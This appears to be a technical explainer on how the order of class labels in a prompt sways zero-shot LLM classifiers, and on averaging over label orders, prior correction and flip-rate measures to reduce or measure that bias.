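# Label-order sensitivity in zero-shot LLM classification, and averaging over option orders to reduce it

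## Classifying text by picking from a list of labels

Text classification means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a product review "positive", "neutral" or "negative", or sorting a message to a bank into one of several dozen kinds of request. The older method is to train a model on many texts that people have already labelled. An instruction-tuned language model, one trained to follow written requests, can classify texts without this step. The user describes the task, lists the categories and pastes in the text, and the model picks a category. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no worked examples.

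An LLM that picks from a list of labels can be swayed by their order. Older classifiers, trained for a single task, lack this weakness because they have one output per category and read no list. When Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) shuffled the labels in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, a classifier of the older kind kept every answer, while ChatGPT changed about a third or more of its answers on each of seven datasets. The usual control is to ask the same question with the labels in several orders, ideally all of them, and average the model's probabilities for each label. How much this corrects a measured accuracy depends on how much the original order raised or lowered it.

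### The prompt and the answer

A typical prompt for sorting reviews looks like this:

```
Classify the sentiment of the review. Choose one option.

Review: The room was clean and the station is close by.

A. neutral
B. positive
C. negative

Reply with one letter.
```

Here is the same prompt with the list reversed:

```
Classify the sentiment of the review. Choose one option.

Review: The room was clean and the station is close by.

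A. negative
B. positive
C. neutral

Reply with one letter.
```

The words "neutral", "positive" and "negative" are the class labels, and the symbols beside them are the option letters. Some prompts omit the letters. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, listed the class names in quotation marks and had the model write one out. Wang, Cai and colleagues numbered their labels, which suits lists longer than the alphabet.

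A program can get the answer without letting the model write anything. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program looks up the probabilities of the option letters, ignores everything else, and rescales them to add up to 1. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, write this as

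P(letter k | text, order) = p(letter k) / [p(letter 1) + … + p(letter K)]

where p is the model's raw next-token probability and K is the number of options. The prediction is the label beside the most probable letter.

Suppose that under the first prompt the model puts 0.50 on A, 0.10 on B and 0.30 on C, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.56 for neutral, 0.11 for positive and 0.33 for negative. Under the second prompt the model puts 0.42 on A, 0.12 on B and 0.36 on C, which rescales to 0.47 for negative, 0.13 for positive and 0.40 for neutral. The model picks A both times, so the review's predicted label changes from neutral to negative.

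The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then match the text to a label. Matching can be easy. Li and colleagues found that more than 95% of outputs were exactly one of the listed stances, so they used them unchanged. But this method doesn't produce label probabilities. When a commercial service doesn't provide them, Liusie and colleagues suggest sampling many answers, discarding any that are not option letters, and using the frequencies of the rest to approximate the probabilities.

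A model's first-token probabilities and its written answer can indicate different labels. Reading the probabilities made sense for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions poorly and so produced free text that was hard to interpret, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains. The case is weaker for instruction-tuned models. In the comparison in *My Answer is C* (2024), first-token probabilities poorly predicted what the models wrote and showed more bias towards particular options than the written answers did. A study that reads letter probabilities may therefore overstate how often the same model's written answers would change when the options are reordered.

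Those comparisons date from 2024, and users of some newer models may be able to get only the written answer, because the models generate hidden tokens besides the one-character reply even with reasoning switched off. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in most of the ten commercial and open models they tested in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*

### Sensitivity, preference and flips

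*Order sensitivity* is any change in a model's answer or probabilities that comes only from listing the same options in another order, whichever position the change favors. A *position preference* is a tendency to choose whatever option is at a certain place in the list, often the first. A *letter preference* is a tendency to choose a certain option letter, whatever option it marks.

The two prompts above always put A first, so they can't distinguish a position preference from a letter preference. Separating the two requires breaking that link. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) used arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters in a task where Qwen, a vision-language model, had to choose the best of several images. Qwen still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread, so position was enough to produce the preference in this case.

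A model can also be order-sensitive without having an overall preference for any position, as Liusie and colleagues point out. In a two-label task, for example, a model might choose the first label on half of the texts it is undecided about and the second label on the other half. Reversing the list would change its answer on all of those texts, even though it chooses each position equally often. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Llama model, which changed its answer on 54.7% of exam questions with one prompt format and 53.3% with another. The spread in its accuracy across the letters that held the right answer, however, fell from 5.56 with the first format to 0.81 with the second. A test for position preference alone would have missed most of the instability in the second format.

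The *flip rate* measures how often the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. It must be counted by label, not by letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a question that a model answers "A" under every rotation of the list. The answer looks stable, but the model has chosen a different option each time.

Studies also use the same name for different counts. Ok and colleagues show each question with its options in every rotation, moving the last option to the front each time, and count the question as flipped if any rotation changes the answer. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, do the same with six sampled orders, because they want to know whether an answer *can* change. Adding orders can raise this count but never lower it. Paruchuri and colleagues found that three orders caught most of the flips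 that six did.

Another approach counts disagreements between pairs of orders. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tests each of 30 texts with the labels in a main order and in four reorderings. The flip rate is the share of the 120 comparisons with the main order in which the chosen label differs. Wang, Cai and colleagues compared one pair of random orders for each text. Liusie and colleagues compare probabilities instead of labels and average the divergence between any two orders, which also detects shifts too small to change the answer.

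The cheapest count compares two fixed orders, usually a list and its reversal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues numbered five sentiment labels from "very negative" to "very positive" and then the other way round. (Their prompts included five labelled examples per class, so the test was not zero-shot.)

The flip rate depends heavily on how flips are counted. For example, a model might label a text positive under five of the six possible orders of three labels and neutral under the sixth. If any change counts, the text has flipped. If every pair of orders is compared, 5 of the 15 pairs disagree, so the text contributes a third of a flip. If only two fixed orders are compared, it contributes one flip when the sixth order is one of them and none otherwise. A thousand such texts would have a flip rate of 100% by the first count and 33% by the second. Ok and colleagues prove that disagreement between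 two orders never exceeds the any-change count, provided that count covers both orders.

Some flips have nothing to do with order. Many systems add randomness when they pick each token, so the same prompt can produce two answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran an identical prompt twice with that randomness on, using 200 sentences from film reviews, and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its label on 16% of them. Reversing the order of the labels changed 21%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Paruchuri and colleagues handle this by running a single order six times and subtracting that flip rate from the rate across orders. *Maya a1* (2026), an evaluation of a model built for multiple-choice decisions, warns that ambiguous texts also keep the flip rate above zero, so it compares models only on identical items.

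### How a list of classes differs from an exam question

Much of the research on option order uses exam questions, each with its own four or so answers. "A" might be a date in one question and a chemical in the next. If the right answers fall evenly across the letters, a model that leans towards A will get some questions right and others wrong because of it, and the number of times it answered A is of no interest in itself.

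Classification prompts usually list the labels in the same order for every text, so any preference for a position favors the same label each time. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, shows this with satellite images that a vision-language model had to sort into ten types of land. "Annual crop" came first in every prompt. One 4-billion-parameter model assigned 17.6% of its probability to that class, though about 10% of the images belonged there. Pasture, in sixth place, received 3.1% against a true share of 6.7%. The bias is systematic, so adding more images would not average it out.

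Real collections also have uneven classes, which makes accuracy depend on label order. Consider 1,000 reviews, of which 70% are neutral, 15% positive and 15% negative. Suppose the model labels 800 of them correctly under every order. The other 200 have the same mix of classes (140 neutral, 30 positive and 30 negative), and the model gives each of them whichever label is listed first.

| First label in the list | Undecided reviews it gets right | Overall accuracy | Estimated neutral | Estimated positive | Estimated negative |
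|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 140 | 94% | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| positive | 30 | 83% | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| negative | 30 | 83% | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Mean over all six orders | 66.7 | 86.7% | 62.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| True shares | | | 70% | 15% | 15% |

Listing neutral first gives 14 points of accuracy on the undecided reviews, while listing either negative or positive first gives 3. The mean over all orders is 6.7 points, which is what a user should expect on average from picking one order at random and keeping it.

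The model distinguishes the classes equally well in every row. The extra 11 points arise because the list position it is biased toward happens to hold the most common class. They would disappear if the same prompt, with neutral first, were used on a collection that was 70% negative and 15% neutral. A researcher who tried a few orders and kept the best would therefore get a gain that depends on the sample's mix of classes.

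Accuracy can also hide the problem. The positive-first and negative-first prompts both score 83% but disagree on 200 of the 1,000 reviews. Someone tracking customer complaints would report 32% negative reviews with one prompt and 12% with the other, when the true share is 15%. Averaging the estimates over all six orders helps, but the estimated share of neutral reviews is still about seven percentage points too low, because averaging spreads the undecided reviews evenly over three classes that are not equally common.

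Real models are less extreme than this one, and their undecided texts probably have a different mix of classes from the rest. Imbalanced classes are common, though. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by type of contribution. Experts had tagged 79% of them "New Finding" and only about 7.5% "Interesting Hypothesis", and the models' answers were generally least stable on that rare class.

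### The precedent in surveys

Survey researchers knew long before LLMs that the order of options can affect people's answers. In 1987 Krosnick and Alwin, in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement*, proposed a psychological explanation and tested it in the 1984 General Social Survey with a split-ballot experiment, which gives different respondents different versions of a question. The direction of the effect has been hard to establish. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, distinguish primacy, which favours items early in the list, from recency, which favours late ones, and describe the field's results as apparently inconsistent. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people tend to pick late options when they hear the list over the telephone and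 early ones when they fill in the form themselves.

Pew randomises many of its option lists so that no option comes first for everyone. But it generally keeps a scale such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor" in order, because the order helps people place themselves on it, though it may show half the sample the reverse. Sentiment labels also form a scale, so a list running "neutral, positive, negative" may not be quite the same question as one running "positive, neutral, negative".

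Pew says that randomising does not remove order effects and only spreads them randomly. Each respondent normally answers once, in one order, so researchers don't learn how that person would have answered with the list reversed. With a language model, a researcher can submit the same text under all six orders, in separate requests that share no context, and combine the six answers into one.

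## What averaging over orders does in theory

Turning several answers into one prediction takes two decisions: which orders to use, and how to combine the probabilities that the model returns. Write P(i | x, σ) for the probability that the model gives to label i, for text x, when the list stands in order σ. This is the rescaled letter probability, matched back to whichever label stood beside that letter. The permutation average over a set S of orders is

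P̄(i | x) = (1 / |S|) · Σ P(i | x, σ), adding up over every order σ in S

where |S| is the number of orders in the set. The prediction is the label with the highest average.

Liusie and colleagues let S contain all K! orders. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use the average as a baseline for exam questions and also try a smaller set, the K cyclic orders. Reversal averaging needs only the list and its mirror image. For three labels X, Y and Z the sets look like this:

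| Version | Orders in the set | Size for K labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full | XYZ, YZX, ZXY, YXZ, XZY, ZYX | K! |
| Cyclic | XYZ, YZX, ZXY | K |
| Reversal | XYZ, ZYX | 2 |

The formula above takes the mean probability of each label across orders. A second rule takes the geometric mean, by averaging the log probabilities and exponentiating, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A majority vote counts each order's top label as one vote and doesn't use the probabilities, so it also works when a service returns only a written answer.

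The model labeled the hotel review from the opening example neutral under one order and negative under the reverse. Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-probabilities both give 0.48 for neutral, 0.12 for positive and 0.40 for negative, so both methods predict neutral. A majority vote ties between neutral and negative.

Averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms give very different results when a label's probability is close to zero in one order. A label with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 across three orders has an arithmetic mean of 0.60, but averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean of only 0.09 before rescaling. An exact zero is a bigger problem because it has no logarithm. Zeros can easily occur when a researcher estimates probabilities by sampling answers and one label never comes up.

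### Why the full average cannot depend on the order

Suppose one user lists the labels as X, Y, Z and another as Z, Y, X. If both average over all six orders, their programs send the same six prompts in a different sequence. A sum does not depend on the sequence of its terms, so both users get the same average. This holds for any model and for all three combining rules.

Averaging over every order guarantees the same result however the user orders the labels, provided that the model returns the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt and the program does not break ties by position in the user's list. If a service returns only sampled answers, the guarantee holds on average but not for each run. Liusie and colleagues approximate the full average in that case by drawing a random order, sampling one answer, and repeating. The answer frequencies approach the full average as the number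 of draws grows, but two runs with few draws can still disagree.

The cyclic average has a weaker guarantee. Rotating XYZ gives only YZX and ZXY. The other three orders, XZY, ZYX and YXZ, form a separate group of rotations. Users who start from XYZ and XZY therefore send entirely different prompts and may get different answers. With K labels there are (K − 1)! such groups, or more than 10^17 for 20 labels. Reversal averaging guarantees agreement only between a list and its reverse.

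With two labels, all three versions use the same two prompts. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads decisions from the next-token probabilities of open models. On a yes-or-no task, reversing the list changed 18% of answers before averaging over rotations and none afterwards, because the average includes both orders either way.

Users can get the same guarantee for longer lists by sorting the labels alphabetically before rotating them, which Zhang and colleagues describe but did not measure. Any listing of the same labels then produces the same prompts. But sorting the labels and asking only once also makes the answer independent of the user's order, and the model's full preference for the first place remains, now favoring whichever label comes first alphabetically. Invariance to the user's order is therefore weak evidence that a correction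 works. Whether averaging removes the preference depends on how the preference works.

### A letter preference as an amount added to the log score

The usual assumption is that the model has a score for each label, reflecting how well it fits the text, and that each place in the list adds a fixed amount:

log P(i | x, σ) = c_i + b_j − log Z_σ

Here j is the place of label i in order σ, c_i is the label's score, b_j is the amount added for that place, and Z_σ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each label's probability is therefore proportional to a content weight, e^(c_i), times a place multiplier, e^(b_j). The amount b_j includes both the letter preference and the position preference, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a correction need not separate them.

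Now average log P(i | x, σ) over the K rotations. Label i stands once at each place, so across the rotations it collects b_1 + b_2 + … + b_K. So does every other label. The Z terms are also the same for every label, which leaves

(1/K) · Σ log P(i | x, σ) = c_i + (a constant shared by all labels)

Rescaling removes the constant, leaving exactly the probabilities the model would have given if it had no preference for any position. Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give this proof. It works for any set of orders in which each label appears equally often in each position, including the set of all orders.

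Averaging probabilities doesn't cancel the order effect exactly, because the probabilities are rescaled within each order before they are averaged. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out the difference for two options, where a model judges which of two responses is better. Suppose a model with no order effect would prefer the first response with probability 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and that standing first multiplies a response's odds by 4 while standing second divides them by 4. The two orders then give odds of 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, or probabilities of 0.94 and 0.50. The mean of these probabilities is 0.72, whereas averaging the log-odds gives back 0.80.

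Cai and colleagues prove that, with two options, averaging probabilities over orders always picks the same winner as averaging log-odds, but gives a preference closer to one half whenever there is an order effect. This doesn't matter if only the top label is needed, but anyone who accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person will send too many.

The conclusion reverses if the preference is an amount added to the probability itself. *BayesBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, makes this assumption: P(i | x, σ) = p_i + δ_j. The offsets δ must sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1 in every order. Over the K rotations, each label receives each offset once, so the offsets cancel exactly in the mean probability but not in the mean log-probability.

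The log-score version is more plausible for strong preferences, because a fixed offset of −0.05 would push a label with a probability of 0.01 below zero. Under the log-score assumption, the same preference moves close calls a lot and clear cases very little. For example, doubling a label's odds raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.67, but only from 0.990 to 0.995.

### Mean probability over all orders keeps the ranking

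With three or more labels and the log-score assumption, the mean probability over the full set still ranks the labels correctly. The proof pairs up orders. Take two labels i and k with content weights w_i > w_k, and an order that puts i at a place with multiplier m_a and k at a place with multiplier m_b. Its partner is the same order with i and k exchanged. The other labels don't move, so their weights times their multipliers add up to the same total R in both orders. Label i's lead over label k, summed over the two, is

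(w_i·m_a − w_k·m_b) / (w_i·m_a + w_k·m_b + R) + (w_i·m_b − w_k·m_a) / (w_i·m_b + w_k·m_a + R)

Over a common denominator, the top of this fraction simplifies to

R·(w_i − w_k)·(m_a + m_b) + 2·m_a·m_b·(w_i² − w_k²)

Both terms are positive whenever w_i is larger than w_k. Label k may score higher in one of the two orders because of its position, but label i's lead in the other order is always larger. The full set of orders consists entirely of such pairs, so label i has the higher mean.

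### Where the cyclic mean probability fails

Rotations do not come in such pairs. Let labels X, Y and Z have content weights 1.1, 1 and 0, so that X is narrowly the right answer and Z has no chance of being chosen. Let the first, second and third positions have multipliers 1, 2 and 10, so that the model strongly favors whichever label comes last.

| Order | X: weight × multiplier | Y: weight × multiplier | P(X) | P(Y) |
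|---|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ | 1.1 | 2 | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| YZX | 11 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| ZXY | 2.2 | 10 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| **Mean of these three rotations** | | | **0.484** | **0.516** |
| YXZ | 2.2 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.312 |
| XZY | 1.1 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.901 |
| ZYX | 11 | 2 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| **Mean of all six orders** | | | **0.514** | **0.486** |

The cyclic mean picks Y, the wrong label, while the mean over all six orders picks X. The three rotations put each label in each position once, but they don't balance the relative order of X and Y. X comes before Y in two of the three rotations, and the order YXZ, which would counterbalance XYZ, is missing.

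In the three rotations, X's place multiplier is half of Y's, then ten times Y's, then a fifth of Y's. These ratios multiply to 1, so they cancel on the log scale, and averaging log-probabilities over the rotations gives X its correct value of 0.524. Averaging probabilities instead puts Y ahead of X. Because a probability can't exceed 1, X's tenfold advantage in one rotation raises its average too little to offset Y's smaller advantages in the other two.

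The imbalance is greater for longer lists. If one label is d places ahead of another in a list of K labels, it stays ahead in K − d of the K rotations. Adjacent labels in a list of 20 therefore keep their relative order in 19 of the 20 rotations.

A majority vote over the three rotations also picks the wrong label, with two votes for Y and one for X. Over all six orders, the vote ties 3–3. Under the log-score assumption, a vote over all orders can tie the two labels but can never put the weaker one ahead, because for every order that Y wins, X wins the same order with X and Y swapped.

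This example is extreme, with a tenfold preference for the last place and a right answer only 10% better than its rival. Zheng and colleagues treat the mean probability as an approximation to the mean log-probability that holds when a label's probabilities do not vary too much between orders. For a model with mild preferences, the choice between the two averages will rarely change the answer. When it does, averaging log-probabilities is safer over rotations, as long as the probabilities come directly from the model and are not estimated from a few samples.

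### How well the assumption holds

Researchers can test the log-score assumption by reversing the starting list. If the assumption were true, averaging log-probabilities over rotations would recover the model's preference-free probabilities from any starting list, so the reversal would not change the result.

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on eleven open models with two 20-label tasks, classifying messages to a bank by intent and posts by newsgroup. Before averaging, reversing the list changed 32.8% of answers on the bank messages and 33.4% on the newsgroup posts. After averaging log-probabilities over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 13.8% and 18.3%, respectively. So a fixed bias for each list position accounts for roughly half of the order sensitivity in these tests.

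Order sensitivity probably arises in part because a label's score depends on the labels around it. A language model processes the list from left to right, so its representation of each label depends on the labels before it. Rotating the list changes each label's position but mostly keeps its neighbours, while reversing the list changes which labels come before each one.

In the same report, Zhang and colleagues blocked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from relating the options to one another, without changing their positions. On a task with 18 options, its accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary rotation average and 5.6% for guessing. The model evidently needs to compare the options to choose one, and that comparison probably depends at least partly on their order. A method that only moves labels between positions won't exactly cancel this kind of effect. The average over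 all orders still can't depend on the order of the user's list, but it is then a mean over different comparisons, not the single "true" score that the algebra assumes.

### What reversal cancels and what it passes

Multiplying a label's probabilities under a list and its reverse adds its two log scores. A label at place j of K moves to place K + 1 − j in the reversed list, so if place j adds b_j to a label's log score, the two orders together add b_j + b_(K+1−j). With four options, a label at A or D gets the amounts for A and D, and a label at B or C gets those for B and C. Ok and colleagues use this to split any letter preference into a part that cancels and a part that remains.

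If mirrored letters have amounts of equal size and opposite sign, the two add to zero. If they have the same amount, it goes straight through. For four letters, after subtracting the average, every possible preference is a mix of three shapes:

| Preference over A, B, C, D | Description | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | early letters over late ones | cancels |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | alternate letters | cancels |
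| +1, −1, −1, +1 | outer letters over inner ones | survives in full |

Averaging over an order and its reverse completely cancels a bias that declines steadily from A to D, such as +3, +1, −1, −3. A bias toward A alone, such as +3, −1, −1, −1, only partly cancels. The average is +1, −1, −1, +1, which favors the two options listed at A and D.

Ok and colleagues tested this by adding preferences of known shape to real models' stored scores on a set of exam questions. The early-over-late and alternating preferences changed none of the combined answers, but the outer-over-inner preference survived almost in full. The models' own preferences contained both kinds. On four-option benchmarks, the part that survives reversal averaged about half the size of the whole preference, measured by standard deviation.

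With three sentiment labels, averaging over an order and its reverse cannot correct a model's bias for or against the middle position, because the middle label stays in the same place. In the hotel-review prompts, "positive" is option B in both orders, so the average keeps the full effect of any bias for or against B. The same happens to "neutral" when a researcher lists a scale from negative to positive and then reverses it. Reversal does keep the scale readable, which is a good reason to use it.

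### Prior correction

The log-score assumption also allows a correction that takes less compute, because it adjusts the probabilities from a single prompt instead of averaging over several. The results of the K rotations for one text form a square grid of log-probabilities, with a row for each label and a column for each letter. Averaging along a row cancels the effect of the letters and leaves the label's score, which is the permutation average on the log scale. Each letter is paired with every label exactly once, so averaging down a column cancels the effect of the labels and leaves the model's preference for that letter.

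PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose (the name comes from "debiasing with prior estimation"), uses the columns:

1. Take a small sample of the texts, for example 5%, and ask about each one under all K rotations.
2. For each sampled text, average each letter's log-probability over the rotations, then convert the results to probabilities that sum to 1. This is the text's *prior* over letters.
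3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. For every other text, ask once, divide each letter's probability by the averaged prior, and rescale.

The corrected probability of the label beside letter j is proportional to P(letter j | x) / prior(j). Computing it requires no labeled texts.

In the example with place multipliers 1, 2 and 10, the prior is 0.077, 0.154 and 0.769. Under the order XYZ, the model gives X 0.355 and Y 0.645. Dividing each probability by the prior for its place and rescaling gives 0.524 for X and 0.476 for Y. This correction gives the right answer from one prompt, while averaging the probabilities over three rotations gave the wrong one.

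That works because the example satisfies every assumption. The label's score must not depend on the order of the list, nor the letter preference on which label stands beside the letter. PriDe also replaces each text's own letter preference with an average over the sample. This can make a correct answer wrong. For example, if the same model has no letter preference on a text listed in the order YXZ, it correctly prefers X, with probability 0.524. The correction divides Y's probability by the small prior for the first letter and X's by the larger prior for the second, which changes the answer to Y, with probability 0.645.

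When Ok and colleagues applied PriDe to benchmarks with at least three options, 3.5% of questions stopped changing answers when the options were reordered, and 2.7% started. PriDe doesn't force the answers under different orders to agree, whereas averaging over all orders does. Dividing by a prior also doesn't help a model whose preferred position varies from text to text, if its average preference is even.

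Another way to estimate the prior is to average the model's letter probabilities over ordinary inputs, keeping the options in one order instead of rotating them. On exam questions, this average mostly reflects letter preference. The method is riskier for classification because A always stands for the same class, so the average also reflects how common that class is.

Suppose a model has no letter preference, and its average probabilities match the shares in the collection of reviews that is 70% neutral, 15% positive and 15% negative. If it gives a review probabilities of 0.6 for neutral, 0.3 for positive and 0.1 for negative, dividing by those averages and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The correction changes the predicted label from neutral to positive, even though the model had no letter bias to correct.

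Zhang and colleagues use a softened form of this estimate in their tool and warn that it lowers accuracy when the class shares are extreme. Adding it to the rotation average raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.7 points on the two 20-label tasks, but on a larger test of 46,320 mixed decisions it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for one model and from 67.6% to 65.6% for another. PriDe avoids the problem with extreme class shares because it pairs each class with every letter during the estimation. The variant of Liusie and colleagues also avoids it, by finding one weight per letter that makes each letter's average probability over all orders of the list equal 1/K.

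### Two accuracies that both come from averaging

A researcher who has run several label orders can report two different accuracies. The first is the mean accuracy over orders, found by scoring each order separately and averaging the scores. This still measures the ordinary single-prompt classifier, but the result no longer depends on which order the researcher happened to choose. The second is the accuracy of the averaged prediction, found by combining the predictions from all the orders for each text and scoring the resulting answer. This measures a new classifier, and a user gets its accuracy only by running all the orders on every text.

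Suppose a model classifies 100 texts. It labels 60 correctly in three out of four orders and the other 40 correctly in one out of four. Whenever it gets a particular text wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

- Mean accuracy over orders: (60 × 3/4 + 40 × 1/4) / 100 = 55%
- Accuracy of the majority vote: all 60 right and all 40 wrong, so 60%

The five-point gain comes from the voting, not from a better estimate of the original classifier, and voting can also lower accuracy. If the groups are reversed, so that 40 texts are classified correctly in three of the four orders and 60 in only one, the mean accuracy is 45% but the majority vote scores 40%. Voting assigns each text the label it gets most often across orders, so it helps when those labels are mostly right.

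In the first version of the example, averaging makes the 40 texts that were right a quarter of the time always wrong. The flip rate falls from 100% to zero, so a researcher who looked only at that would miss the loss of accuracy. Ok and colleagues saw a partial version of this with reversal averaging, where about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option.

The result also depends on how the orders are combined. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 in one order, and 0.45 against a single rival's 0.55 in each of the other three, the right label's mean probability is 0.575. Averaging the probabilities would therefore give the correct prediction, while a majority vote would choose the rival 3–1.

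Averaging over orders can change the answer for a text only if the model's top label for that text differs between orders. If one label is on top in every order, it also has the highest mean probability, the highest mean log-probability and all the votes. So under any of these rules, accuracy with averaging can't differ from accuracy with any one of the orders by more than the flip rate, the share of texts whose top label changes between orders. A text that gets the same wrong label in every order stays wrong. Reordering also can't fix an ambiguous definition of "neutral" in the prompt or a mistaken answer key.

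Averaging also does not supply information that the model lacks. The imaginary model in the opening section, which gives its 200 undecided reviews whichever label comes first, has a mean accuracy of 86.7% over the six orders. Under a majority vote, each of those reviews gets two votes for every label, which is a tie. Accuracy is then 94% if the program breaks ties in favour of neutral and 83% if it breaks them in favour of positive. The averaged predictions no longer depend on the order of the list, but for the undecided reviews they depend on the tie rule.

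### Flip rate, skew and the spread of letter choices

Many studies of exam questions measure order effects by counting how often a model picks each letter. Ok and colleagues prove that, when each question appears once under each of its K rotations, the unevenness of those counts equals the product of two separate quantities.

Consider a text whose answer does not change. The chosen label moves through all K places as the list rotates, so the model picks each letter exactly once. Such a text contributes a perfectly even share, 1/K for each letter. Only the texts that flip can make the counts uneven. Let FL be the flip rate over the K rotations, counting any change, and let g(r) be the share of the flipping texts' answers that fall on letter r. The share of *all* answers that fall on letter r is then

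f(r) = (1 − FL) · 1/K + FL · g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives f(r) − 1/K = FL · (g(r) − 1/K). Every letter's deviation from an even share shrinks by the same factor, FL, so the standard deviations follow:

SD of f = FL × SD of g

Ok and colleagues call the standard deviation of g the positional skew. For example, suppose that with four labels, 40 of 100 texts flip, and the flipping texts' answers fall 40% on A, 30% on B, 20% on C and 10% on D. The skew is 0.112. The shares over all answers are 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%, with a standard deviation of 0.045, which is 0.40 × 0.112. A model that flips on 80 texts, with answers falling 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%, produces the same overall shares. You therefore can't tell from the letter counts alone whether a model flips rarely but strongly favors some letters, or flips often and favors them only slightly.

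The product also explains why two corrections can have similar pooled scores but different effects. In tests by Ok and colleagues, prior correction mainly lowered the skew, and reversal averaging mainly lowered the flip rate.

The identity holds only if every label appears equally often in every position, as it does in the K rotations and in the full set of orders. If a researcher instead samples four orders at random and one label is at A in three of them, a text that always gets that label adds three A answers even though its label never flips. With random sets of four orders, Ok and colleagues found that the product typically missed the measured spread by about a sixth. Their correction, which needs no answer key, subtracts the uneven share that the stable texts contribute.

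### A bound on flips from accuracy

Accuracy limits how many texts can flip. Over K rotations of N texts the model gives N × K answers. If A is the mean accuracy over those rotations, N × K × (1 − A) of the answers are wrong. A text that flips can't have the right label every time, so it uses up at least one wrong answer. The number of flipping texts, N × FL, is therefore at most N × K × (1 − A), which gives

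FL ≤ K · (1 − A)

With four labels and a mean accuracy of 95%, at most 20% of texts can flip. For the undecided reviews, with three labels and a mean accuracy of 86.7%, the limit is 40%. Their actual flip rate is 20%, because each review that flips is wrong in two of the three rotations rather than one.

The bound can be rearranged to A ≤ 1 − FL/K, so a researcher can use the flip rate to put an upper limit on accuracy without knowing any correct answers. If 40% of texts flip with four labels, the mean accuracy is at most 90%. The limit is not much use for long lists of labels, because with 20 labels even a flip rate of 100% is compatible with 95% accuracy. The same counting over a set of M orders gives FL ≤ M · (1 − A), which is a very weak bound when M is 24.

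The accuracies of any two rotations can also differ by no more than the flip rate, because a text that doesn't flip is either right under every rotation or wrong under every rotation. If 5% of texts flip, the best rotation is at most five points more accurate than the worst.

That guarantee covers only the orders used to compute the flip rate. With three or more labels, the reversed list is not a rotation of the original, so a text can keep its label through every rotation and lose it when the list is reversed. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks under all 24 orders of four options. The flip rate averaged 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orders.

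## Experiments that reorder class labels

An experiment that changes only the order of the class labels can show whether order matters for a given model and task, and how much it matters for the orders tried, if the researcher can rule out randomness in the model's output.

If the researcher draws a new pair of random orders for each text, the share of answers that change estimates how often two random orders produce different answers, even when there are too many orders to test them all. Using the same two orders for every text measures disagreement only between those two. Neither design identifies the texts whose answers would change under an untested order, and neither distinguishes a preference for a position in the list from a preference for an option letter.

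### ChatGPT, Claude 3 and images

In 2023, Wang, Cai and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbered labels twice for each text and sent both prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They counted the texts whose predicted label changed between the two prompts.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Labels | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | the relation between two things named in a sentence | 42 | 87.9% |
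| GoEmotions | the emotion in a Reddit comment | 28 | 69.3% |
| Banking77 | a customer's request to a bank | 77 | 35.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | the topic of a post | 20 | 34.1% |
| MASSIVE | a request to a voice assistant | 60 | 32.8% |

On two revised versions of TACRED, ChatGPT changed its answer 85.9% and 88.6% of the time when the labels were reordered, not far from the 97.6% expected from choosing among the 42 labels at random. The length of the label list does not explain the differences between datasets, since Banking77 has the longest list and one of the lowest rates. Wang, Cai and colleagues think that order has more influence on harder tasks, where the model has less information to use. That is plausible, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

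Wang, Cai and colleagues found that ChatGPT chose labels near the start of the list disproportionately often. On their measure of distance from an even spread, it scored 57.9% on TACRED and 18.8% on Banking77, compared with about 2% for a conventionally trained classifier. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step before answering barely changed the scores (57.6% and 18.6%).

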